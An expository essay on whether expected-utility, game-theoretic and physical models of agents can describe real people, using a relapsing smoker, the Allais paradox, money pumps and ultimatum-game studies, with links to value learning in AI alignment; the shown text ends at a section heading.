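# Whether formal models of agents can describe real people

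## Three ways of modelling a person, and what it means to fit none of them

A formal model of a person is a simplified description, usually a mathematical one, from which we can work out what the person will do, or why. Economists, philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have built many such models, and three kinds are especially common. One treats a person as a single agent who picks whatever scores highest on her own scale of value. Another treats her as a player in a game with other people. A third treats her as a physical process and predicts her behaviour from causes and laws, as one predicts the weather. All three have had real successes, but all three have difficulty describing ordinary people, who change their minds, break their own resolutions and sometimes do what they sincerely deny wanting to do.

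Each of these is a *frame*, a general way of modelling a person that determines what kinds of thing the model contains (wants, players, forces). A frame alone doesn't predict what someone will do, since two economists may agree that a customer maximises something but disagree about everything she will buy.

### Utility, games and physical laws

The *single-optimiser model* describes a person as one agent who chooses whatever maximises a single utility function, perhaps with errors. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. Suppose a man is deciding whether to go for a walk. A dry walk is worth 10 to him, a wet walk 0, and an afternoon at home 6. If he thinks the chance of rain is 30 per cent, the walk has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10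 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so he goes. At 50 per cent, the walk's expected utility is 5, so he stays in. His choice switches at 40 per cent, where both options have an expected utility of 6. The units are arbitrary, since he would make the same choices if all three numbers were doubled and then increased by five.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the classical account of where utilities come from, a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose that an agent can compare any two lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes (completeness), that her preferences never run in a circle (transitivity), that they do not flip abruptly when probabilities shift a little (continuity), and that mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves her preference between them unchanged (independence). Then there is a utility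 function whose expected value ranks the lotteries just as she does. She behaves *as if* she were maximising that expected value, though she need not calculate it. The theorem does not show that real people meet the four conditions.

The man deciding whether to go out can treat the chance of rain as fixed, but he can't treat other people's choices that way, because they take into account what he will choose. Game theory deals with such cases, in which, according to *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), each agent's decision affects the outcome for all the others. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A *player model* describes people in this way, each choosing based on what the others will do. Its standard solution is the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player would gain by switching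 alone.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with illustrative payoffs, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. An observer who treated the pair as a single optimiser would wrongly infer from this outcome that the pair prefers mutual defection.

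A *physical model* predicts a person from causes and laws without attributing wants or beliefs to her. It needs a description of her present state and a rule for how that state changes. If her body clears half of a drug every two hours, a quarter of the dose remains after four hours, whatever she thinks about the matter. Physical models can also reproduce behaviour that looks purposeful. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, describes how control theorists would treat the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled organism with no nervous system that finds the shortest route through a maze to food. They write one equation for each stretch of its tubing:

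dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the density of protoplasm in stretch *i*, and ρᵢ* is a reference level that depends on the nutrients nearby. The sum runs over the neighbouring stretches. α sets how strongly the density moves towards its reference level, and β sets how strongly it evens out with its neighbours. The equation has no term for a map of the maze or a desire for food. Hallgren adds that developmental biologists describe the same organism as pursuing goals, while cognitive scientists would likely deny that it is an agent.

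### A smoker at a party

A woman who has smoked for years resolves to stop and tells her friends. Some weeks later, at a party, one of them lights a cigarette and offers her one.

On the single-optimiser model, she takes a cigarette if smoking has the higher expected utility for her and refuses otherwise. This leaves out her conflict with herself over which option ought to have the higher utility. On the player model, she answers based on what she expects her friend to think and do next, just as he made the offer based on how he expected her to answer. This leaves out what she would do alone on the balcony with the same packet. On the physical model, the weeks without nicotine, the wine and the smell of smoke make it more or less likely that her arm will reach out. This leaves out her resolution as something she can keep or break.

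A defender of any of the frames can extend it to cover her case. An economist can add the satisfaction of keeping one's word to her utility function, and a neuroscientist can point out that a resolution is a brain state like any other. With enough additions, each frame can probably accommodate whatever she does, so the claim that she fits none of them needs a better test of fit than whether they can be made to accommodate her.

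### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguishes three strategies, or "stances", that a person might use to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer.

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but for a chess computer the calculation would be hopelessly long. In everyday life, people use the physical stance when a machine breaks down, for example to predict that nothing will happen when they type because the computer is not plugged in.

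Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that each part will do what it is there to do. In an example from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method works only for designed behaviour, so predicting what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics.

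Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In Dennett's procedure, one works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to desire, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires in light of those beliefs. One begins by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as the evidence requires. This is the only method that works against a strong chess program. Dennett regarded the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person may take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

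These stances only partly match the three frames. The physical stance corresponds to the physical model, but the intentional stance covers both the single-optimiser model and the player model. Dennett called game theory "inescapably Intentional" and said the same of economic explanation. The intentional stance also requires fewer assumptions than either model. The smoker's friend can predict that she will hesitate without assuming that her preferences are complete, let alone that they can be expressed as numbers.

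The design stance is a fourth way of modelling a person, distinct from the three frames, and much of psychology uses it. For example, a psychologist might say that the smoker has a habit that a drink and a lit cigarette nearby will trigger. This explanation describes a mechanism but not its physics, and it does not depend on her wanting anything. Dennett thought that the more lapses of reason we have to allow for in someone, the more cumbersome our intentional predictions become, until we drop the assumption of rationality and predict from the design stance instead.

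It is awkward to speak of design where there was no designer. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010), writing about technical artefacts, found two ways to spell out the design stance, only one of which presupposes taking the intentional stance towards a designer. For human beings, Dennett appeals to natural selection instead of a designer, but this leaves him relying on the claim that evolution has made people generally good reasoners.

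Another approach that cuts across the frames comes from neuroscience. It treats an agent as an active predictor, whose goal is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. Levine gives the example of a creature whose goal puts nearly all the probability on a body temperature of 37°C, so it finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Economists use different vocabulary, but much of the mathematics is the same. If the utility of an observation is defined as the logarithm of its probability under the goal, then minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. The approach also adds a separate term that rewards the agent for learning about the world.

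### Four jobs for a model

We might use a model of the smoker to predict her behaviour, explain it, work out what she wants, or guide how others should treat her. Arguments over whether people "are" agents often go wrong because one side is thinking of prediction and the other of a different use.

Either prediction or explanation can succeed without the other. In *True Believers*, Dennett discusses Robert Nozick's thought experiment about Martians who know enough physics to predict human behaviour particle by particle. The Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But unless they also see him as placing an order, they miss that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett holds that this pattern is objectively there, and that someone could predict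 the physical events perfectly without seeing it.

His earlier paper describes the opposite case. If you ask a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. Dennett would have bet on this, and rightly. But the prediction would hold equally well for any Martians we could talk to, so we learn nothing from it about how human minds work. It assumes intelligence, which is what psychology has to explain. Dennett calls this taking out a loan, which the theorist must repay by describing a mechanism.

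Successful prediction also does not establish what someone wants. Dennett imagines crediting the lectern in his lecture hall with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the prediction is worthless because everybody already knew that, and Dennett chose the lectern's desire to fit. Similarly, an economist who adjusts the smoker's utility function each time she surprises him can match all her past behaviour without learning anything about what she wants.

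What people say about their own wants creates a further difficulty. Suppose the smoker says she wants to stop and then takes the cigarette. Dennett discusses the parallel case of a person who avows contradictory beliefs. We must either overrule what he tells us in order to treat him as rational, or take his word and credit him with an irrational set of beliefs. Dennett finds neither position stable, and the same problem seems to arise for avowed wants. In *True Believers* he goes further, claiming that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. A stricter realist would reply that the smoker does want one thing or the other, and that the intentional stance is too imprecise to find out which. The dispute matters to anyone trying to give her what she wants.

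The last job, guiding treatment, raises questions that predictive accuracy cannot settle. Dennett describes an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively does the reverse of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant has the right model and gets results, but Dennett calls what he is doing "radically unlike normal interpersonal relations". Similarly, a host at the party who quietly clears away the ashtrays and steers the smoker into another room may be using the best predictive model of her available. She might thank him, but she might also object that he could have talked to her.

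A model can also shift from describing how a person chooses to prescribing how she should. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats the two separately. It first surveys the limits of rational choice theory as a description of people, then criticises expected utility theory as a standard for how people or machines ought to choose. The separation is needed because someone may grant that people are poor at maximising utility and still think they should try to do better. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that rational choice theory has wrongly replaced the question of what people care about with the question of what they should do to maximise utility.

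The claim that the smoker fits none of the three frames is therefore better understood to mean that no single model does all four jobs for her. Each frame contains some model that matches what she did at the party. But a model that forecasts her relapse may not show what she wants, and a model that gives weight to her resolution may forecast badly.

### Why the question arises in agent foundations

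*Agent foundations* is the study of what it takes for anything, whether a person, a firm or a machine, to have goals and beliefs and to act on them. The people who study it mostly do so because they worry about artificial intelligence. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes it as an attempt to understand powerful agents that do not exist yet, and therefore as closer to theoretical computer science than to an experimental subject. Hallgren reports that researchers who discuss agent foundations typically have in mind utility maximisers that update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) accepts that different fields may need different concepts of agency, but says that the utility-based one underlies human decision-making.

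Human beings are an obvious but uncomfortable test of any such theory. An anonymous critic, replying to Altair, observed that people are well approximated as agents in some respects and poorly in others, and suggested that sorting out which is which might be the most important thing the field could do. Some researchers in the field deny that any one description of a person's wants is the true one, because even a thermostat can be described as wanting a warm house or only a warm ground floor, depending on whether the upstairs vents are open. Others suspect that a person is a *composite agent*, an agent made of other agents as a firm is made of employees, and complain that nobody has good mathematics for such things.

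These doubts matter in practice for *value learning*, inferring what people want from what they do and say so that a machine can act on it. This requires some model of how wants lead to behaviour. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) generally assume that a person's values can be recovered, or at least approximated, by observing her behaviour. A household assistant built on that assumption, using the single-optimiser model with no allowance for error, would see the smoker take the cigarette, infer that she wanted it, and order her more.

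## The view that a person is one optimiser who makes errors

The assistant that orders the smoker more cigarettes wrongly treats everything she does as something she wants. An economist can correct this error and keep the single-optimiser model by assuming that the smoker has one utility function, which may well rank abstaining above smoking, and that her behaviour follows it imperfectly.

This view is attractive partly because it makes sense of calling the cigarette a slip. That means she would have done something else had she chosen well, and a utility function defines what choosing well is. It also helps with cases nobody has observed. If we know how much she values health, company and money, we can estimate how she would respond to a tax she has never paid. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on AI safety, adds that a machine that only imitates people will at best match them,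 while one with an accurate model of their goals could do better on their behalf.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The mathematical case rests on the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Write A ≿ B for "she likes A at least as much as B", A ~ B for indifference, and pA + (1 − p)B for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the four conditions, or axioms, in roughly this form:

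- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.
- *Independence*: if A ≿ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p.

Conversely, if the expected value of some utility function u ranks lotteries as she does, her preferences meet all four axioms. This function is unique apart from the choice of units and zero point.

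The theorem makes strength of preference measurable. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be 0.75. If a 1/10 chance of Cardiff had been enough to match Bangkok, Bangkok would be 0.1, only slightly better than Amsterdam.

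These numbers do not allow comparisons between people. One traveller may love Cardiff and another may think it only the least bad option, yet both may give identical answers about every lottery. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, whereas a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to estimate the chance of bad weather herself. Leonard Savage dealt with this in 1954 by deriving both a utility function and a probability function from a person's preferences among acts. His proof requires the person to have preferences even about acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

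Because the theorem leaves open whether anyone meets the axioms, defenders of the single-optimiser model need separate reasons to think that people do, or at least that they should. Continuity, for example, implies that someone who wants $10 would accept some very small chance of death to get it. Many people say that they would accept none, but the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death. Transitivity and independence have caused longer arguments.

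### Paying to end up where you started

The best-known argument for transitivity is that someone could exploit a person whose preferences run in a circle. Gustafsson retells an example from 1955 in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A dean has offered an academic a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The academic would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C because it is more prestigious for slightly less money, and A to B for the same reason. The dean swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, taking a $20 bribe each time. The academic ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

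The main objection is that the academic could look ahead. If he knows which offers are coming, he can see that once he holds B he will pay to get A back. Accepting B would therefore leave him with A and less money, which he likes less than C. So he buys C and stops there, having paid $20 for something he preferred to his original contract.

Gustafsson's answer is to change the order of the offers so that looking ahead makes things worse. The dean begins by offering to leave the academic alone with contract A for $20. If he refuses, the dean offers him B. If he refuses that as well, the dean offers him C, and if he refuses everything he keeps A for nothing. The academic reasons backwards:

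- At the last stage he would take C, since he prefers it to A.
- At the second stage he is therefore really choosing between B and C, so he would take B.
- At the first stage he is therefore really choosing between B and A less $20. He prefers A by more than $20, so he pays.

He has now paid for a contract that he could have kept for free, and he did it with full knowledge of the offers.

He might still object that "A less $20, when I could have had A for nothing" is a different and worse outcome than "A less $20", and that he never preferred it to B. Gustafsson replies that if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices will count as irrational. On his rule, two outcomes are the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. That seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it means we need some view of what a person may reasonably care about before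 we can make the argument.

The argument is also about how people ought to choose, so it gives weaker support to a claim about how they do choose. An academic who noticed the dean's trick would presumably revise his ranking, so we shouldn't expect cycles to survive large and repeated losses. But few people ever meet someone who exploits their preferences this way. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she takes the smaller amount for her health. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Her preferences form a cycle, and she could keep them for years without losing anything.

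### The Allais choices

People violate independence more obviously. The French economist Maurice Allais introduced the following problem in 1953, and the prizes here are those used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An organiser draws one of 100 numbered tickets. People choose first between L₁ and L₂, then between L₃ and L₄.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
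| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

On average L₁ pays $2,409 and L₂ pays $2,400, while L₃ pays $825 and L₄ pays $816. Many people choose L₂ from the first pair and L₃ from the second. They would rather have $2,400 for certain than run a 1 per cent risk of nothing, but when they will probably win nothing anyway, an extra 1 per cent risk seems worth taking for a larger prize.

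No utility function fits both choices. If someone prefers L₂ to L₁, then

u(2400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2500) + 0.66u(2400).

Subtracting 0.66u(2400) from both sides leaves

0.34u(2400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2500).

If she also prefers L₃ to L₄, then

0.67u(0) + 0.33u(2500) > 0.34u(2400) + 0.66u(0).

Subtracting 0.66u(0) from both sides leaves

0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2500) > 0.34u(2400),

which is the reverse of what the first choice required. The contradiction does not depend on how much she values money, because u can be any function at all.

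One response is to redescribe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings regret, so the $0 in L₁ is worse than the $0 in L₃, and the contradiction disappears. Another response is to change the theory. The philosopher Lara Buchak adds a risk function r, which expresses how far a person will trade the chance of something good against the risk of something bad. A gamble's value is then the utility of its worst prize plus each successive improvement in utility, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. For illustration, suppose that utility is simply dollars and r(p) = p^1.25. Then L₁ scores 0.99^1.25 × 2,400 + 0.33^1.25 × 100, or about 2,395, which is less than the 2,400 of L₂. L₃ scores about 625 and L₄ about 623. An agent maximising this one quantity therefore makes both of the common choices, L₂ over L₁ and L₃ over L₄. Allais's problem counts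 against expected utility, but a person could still be one optimiser of some other kind.

### Noise, bias and the cost of thinking

Defenders who would rather keep expected utility can treat the failures as errors. The commonest way to do so is to make choice a matter of probability:

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available options b. The number β measures reliability. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time. For any β in between, she often makes mistakes that cost her little and seldom makes expensive ones, which is roughly what one would hope of a sensible person.

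Suppose that the smoker smokes on 7 evenings in 10. With two options, the rule implies that

P(smoke) / P(abstain) = exp(β[U(smoke) − U(abstain)]) = 7/3,

so U(smoke) − U(abstain) = ln(7/3)/β, or about 0.85 in units of 1/β. If β is 1 the difference is 0.85, and if β is 10 it is 0.085. Her behaviour fixes only the product of the two. If the figure comes from just ten evenings, it is also very uncertain: the usual 95 per cent margin runs from about −0.5 to 2.2, so even the sign is in doubt.

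A longer record would settle the sign, but it wouldn't help a woman who sincerely wants to stop, because under this rule she prefers whatever she does more than half the time. A craving pushes her choices in one direction, whereas noise only makes them less reliable.

Modellers therefore add bias terms. Suppose the figure of 7 evenings in 10 came entirely from parties, and she smokes on only 3 evenings in 10 at home. The estimated difference at home is ln(3/7), or about −0.85. An observer who thinks her behaviour at home reflects what she wants will conclude that she prefers to abstain and that parties add a bias of about 1.7 towards smoking. Another observer might think that she shows her real preference among friends and that something about being at home holds her back. Both explanations fit the record equally well, and researchers in value learning have proved a formal version of this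 problem.

To choose between them, we need an account of where people go wrong, which the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?* calls a mistake model. One proposal there assumes, in effect, that people may be mistaken in anything they do, but not in what they say about how they want their lives to go. On that assumption, the smoker wants to stop. But the person who proposed this said in reply that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

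Noise can't explain the Allais choices either. The algebra above shows that the difference in expected utility between L₂ and L₁ is exactly the same as that between L₄ and L₃. So if β is the same for both pairs, anyone who follows the rule is as likely to choose L₂ from the first pair as L₄ from the second. Most people choose L₂, so most should also choose L₄, but they don't.

The rule also goes wrong when options resemble each other. If a second friend offers the smoker an identical packet, she has two equally good ways to smoke and one to abstain, and the rule assigns them odds of 7 to 7 to 3. Her predicted chance of smoking rises from 70 per cent to 82 per cent (14/17) merely because there are two packets. A modeller can prevent this by counting the packets as one option, but has to know in advance which differences the smoker ignores.

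Some researchers therefore build the shortcuts people take into the model. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studies choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier interviews had found that some people care whether a patient has any dependents but ignore how many. In the model, a person first simplifies each feature in ways like this and then compares the simplified patients, for example by the Bradley–Terry rule, which for two options is the noisy-choice rule in another notation. Cousins and colleagues replaced the classical axioms with weaker ones because, they say, decades of experiments show that people systematically violate the originals. The model still gives each option a score and includes some noise, but the score now reflects how a person thinks as well as what she values.

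*Resource rationality*, a theory associated with the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, offers a reason for the shortcuts. Thinking takes time and effort, so the best way to decide is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to that time and effort. Someone who estimates a quantity by starting from a rough guess and adjusting it does well to stop early if each adjustment helps less than the last. Her answers will lean towards the first guess, and an observer who ignored the time and effort of thinking would call that a bias.

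Suppose the smoker picks the better option 60 per cent of the time if she answers her friend without thinking, and 90 per cent of the time if she stops to reflect. Suppose also that reflecting in the middle of a conversation lowers her utility by 2 units. If the better option is worth 5 units more than the other, the expected gain from reflecting is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units, so she does better to answer without thinking. If it is worth 50 units more, the expected gain is 15 units, so she does better to reflect.

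Resource rationality explains an isolated lapse better than a long habit. Several cigarettes a week for years matter far more than one, so an hour's thought about how to handle parties would soon be worth the effort. A defender can answer that the smoker has done the thinking but finds it hard to resist. That may be true, but it adds another kind of effort that nobody has measured. Resource rationality makes definite predictions only when researchers measure such effort separately, for instance by varying how much time people have, instead of inferring it from the behaviour they hope to explain.

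### Choosing "as if"

All these repairs assume that the smoker has preferences that her choices may fail to express. Economists who follow the theory of *revealed preference* don't assume this. When they say she prefers smoking, they mean only that she smokes when she could have abstained. Oxford University Press' *Making economics more human* quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who praises the theory because it "pays attention only to what people do". Weymark, who has analysed Binmore's method, finds that it rests on "as if" reasoning. People whose choices are consistent behave as if they were maximising something, and the theorist claims nothing about what happens in their heads. Binmore therefore warns against saying that the smoker took the cigarette *because* it had the higher utility, since theorists assign it the higher utility because she takes it.

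*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) concludes that psychology and brain science cannot refute an economic model. On this view, a discovery about the brain bears on economics only if it leads to a new prediction about choices, which economists can then test by observing choices.

For some purposes this is a good defence. An official who wants to know how far a tax will reduce cigarette sales needs to know how purchases respond to prices and does not need to study cravings. *Making economics more human* accepts this but points out that the same method works on rats, which switch from Tom Collins mix to root beer when the first requires more lever presses. The paper argues that the method tells us only about outcomes and omits the purposes for which people act. Few economists seem to have accepted all of Gul and Pesendorfer's position. Ross (2022), in *Economics is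 converging with sociology but not with psychology*, knows of no prominent theorist who fully agreed with them in print, and he considers their case more assertion than argument.

The "as if" defence is also hard to reconcile with the idea of error. If preferring is just choosing, the smoker cannot choose against her preference, and β or a bias term has nothing to measure. It is hard to see how a defender of the single-optimiser model can say that the smoker makes mistakes while declining to say anything about her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. Anyone who wants to help the smoker, and not just forecast her spending, probably has to agree with them.

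### Whether any behaviour would fit

Critics have long suspected that the single-optimiser model survives because nothing could count against it. We can construct a utility function for any behaviour. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of things the smoker did last year and 0 to every other sequence, she maximised her utility perfectly. A participant in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* uses a respectable version of this construction. He argues that people may violate the axioms, but if we can rank whole sequences of actions from best to worst, some utility function will make the best sequence optimal.

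The economist Geoffrey Hodgson separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people maximise their payoffs, such as the money they take home from an experiment. This claim is testable, and many experiments have refuted it. The second is that people maximise utility, which may depend on anything. Hodgson considers this claim strictly unfalsifiable, and so unable to explain what causes people's behaviour.

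The usual reply is that the claim regains its content once we restrict what utility may depend on. Suppose we record whether the smoker smokes on each of ten evenings, and that she makes no errors and is never indifferent. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records. If her utility may depend on the date, every record fits some utility function. If it may depend only on whether she smokes, just two records fit, because she must smoke on all ten evenings or on none. If it may also depend on whether she has company, and she has company on some of the evenings but not others, four records fit. Each further thing we let her care about makes the model easier to satisfy and less informative, and we can check whether it was worth adding by predicting the next ten evenings.

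This answers the objection as far as prediction goes, but someone still has to choose the restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two grounds for choosing it. The empirical ground is a trade-off between fitting what a person does and keeping the account of her simple. The normative ground is a view about which differences between outcomes she could reasonably care about. It seems reasonable to care about regret, but not about the date. Some theorists instead accept that any behaviour will fit expected utility theory, and treat the theory as a way of organising what we know about someone's beliefs and desires. They can still use it to describe the smoker, but they can't cite this as evidence that the theory is true.

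### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the axiom that people violate most understandably. Gustafsson mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country. He may prefer neither option and yet not be indifferent between them. Suppose the army offers him slightly better pay. If he had been exactly indifferent, the extra money should settle the matter. It probably doesn't, although he certainly prefers the army with better pay to the army without it. His preferences are *incomplete*, which means that some pairs of options are neither ranked nor judged equal.

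Decision theorists often represent such a person by a set of utility functions instead of one. He prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well on every function in the set and better on at least one. Suppose that he has two:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Care for his mother | 10 | 5 |
| Join the army | 6 | 9 |
| Join the army with better pay | 6.1 | 9.1 |

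Both functions rank joining up with better pay above joining up with worse pay, but they differ on where staying at home with his mother ranks. A common rule lets him choose any option unless both functions rank some other option above it. He may therefore stay at home or join up with better pay, but he shouldn't accept the worse pay when the better is on offer.

Gustafsson believes that even this much incompleteness is irrational, and he uses a money pump to argue for this too. Suppose the young man holds the better-paid army post. Someone offers to exchange it for staying at home, and then offers to exchange that for the worse-paid post. Neither exchange gives him something he likes less than what he has at the time, but after both he is worse off than when he started. He could avoid this by cautiously refusing the first exchange. Gustafsson therefore constructs a longer series of offers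 in which a cautious person ends up paying for something he could have kept.

That argument depends on several further principles, notably that only the options still open should affect what it is rational to do now. A young man who refused the worse-paid post because he had earlier given up the better one would avoid the loss. Gustafsson thinks he would be basing his choice on a sunk cost. Many people would call this ordinary consistency, so the case against incomplete preferences seems weaker than the case against circular ones.

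Gustafsson also makes completeness less demanding than it sounds. The young man needs only a way to compare any two options when the question comes up, not a stored ranking of every pair, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. But Sartre's example is troubling because the young man may have no such way, however long he thinks.

Much of the single-optimiser picture still holds if we allow that a person cannot compare some options. Each function in the set still obeys the other axioms, and the young man still turns down any option that is worse than another according to all of them. But we can no longer give each option a single number or assume that his choice shows which option he preferred. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who must choose between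 options she cannot compare may appear to have limited rationality, since she may choose differently on different days.

An observer could easily mistake the gap for noise. Under the noisy-choice rule, someone who is indifferent between two options chooses each half the time, and improving one of them by 0.1 (in units of 1/β) raises the chance of choosing it only to 52.5 per cent. The young man chooses only once, and reliably detecting so small a shift would take well over a thousand choices.

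## The view that people are players in games with one another

Sartre's young man can take his time, because his options stay the same while he thinks. The smoker at the party faces someone who is also making choices, and she may accept a cigarette from her friend because she thinks refusing would look like a reproach.

A single-optimiser model with bias terms would represent only that parties make her more likely to smoke. A player model would also include a reason, which leads to a new prediction. If she accepts cigarettes mainly to avoid offending her friend, she should refuse more often once he tells her he wouldn't mind, even though she likes cigarettes as much as before.

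People also change what they do when others act on predictions about them, which a model of one agent facing a passive world leaves out. Suppose, as Azaria does in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* (2022), that a self-driving car stops on a highway whenever it predicts that a pedestrian is about to cross. Its designers may have based the prediction on excellent records of how pedestrians behave, but the pedestrians in those records expected cars to keep going. Once people notice that this car stops, more of them will cross, and some children will step forward just to make it brake.

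### Dividing a sum of money

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) tested the player model with one of the simplest games, the *ultimatum game*. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way. If she refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose that both players care only about money, and that each knows this about the other. The responder prefers any amount to nothing, so she will accept the smallest coin. The proposer foresees this and offers only that. However, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out that every possible division is a Nash equilibrium. If the responder is set on refusing anything below half, for example, the proposer does best to offer half. To predict tiny offers, we must also assume that proposers ignore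 threats that a responder would not want to carry out.

In the original experiment, according to Falk's lecture notes, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 21 proposers offered 37 per cent of the sum on average, and seven of them offered half. In a repetition a week later, the average offer was 32 per cent, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers. Fehr and Schmidt report a similar pattern in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), where 71 per cent of 875 offers pooled from several countries were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent were below a fifth. Even when Indonesian players divided a sum worth three months of their income, 57 per cent of offers were still between 40 and 50 per cent.

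In *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014), van Damme argues that game theory requires each player to have a utility function, but that function need not be her own income. He is replying to some economists who took these results to refute the theory. A responder who turns down an offer of 2 out of 10 is making a mistake if she wants only money, but she may be choosing well if she would rather have nothing than accept such treatment. The experiments therefore rule out the assumption that players are both rational and purely selfish, but leave open which of the two to give up.

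### The same game in fifteen small societies

Nearly all the early players were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), took the game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with stakes of a day or two's wages. Most participants played anonymously. Average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent, against about 44 per cent in industrial societies, and refusals varied even more:

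| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

The Au and the Gnau refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones. In their societies, accepting a large gift makes the receiver subordinate and obliges him to repay it whenever the giver chooses. Aché hunters leave their kill at the edge of the camp for others to find and share. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players faced with a strange experiment asked themselves "What familiar situation is this game like?" and acted accordingly.

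Two features of a society accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers: how much its members gain from working together and how much they trade in markets. Players' sex, age and wealth had no clear relation to their offers. The 68 per cent figure is suggestive at best, because it comes from fewer than twenty groups, which the researchers themselves had ranked on both features.

The refusals of generous offers are harder for the player model to explain. The experimenter's instructions set the payoffs, but a Gnau man who turns down 6 out of 10 is apparently responding to debts that those payoffs don't include. A game theorist can add the debts to the game, but only after learning about them from an ethnographer. Other social scientists would instead say that the man is following a norm about gifts.

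### Guessing what others will guess

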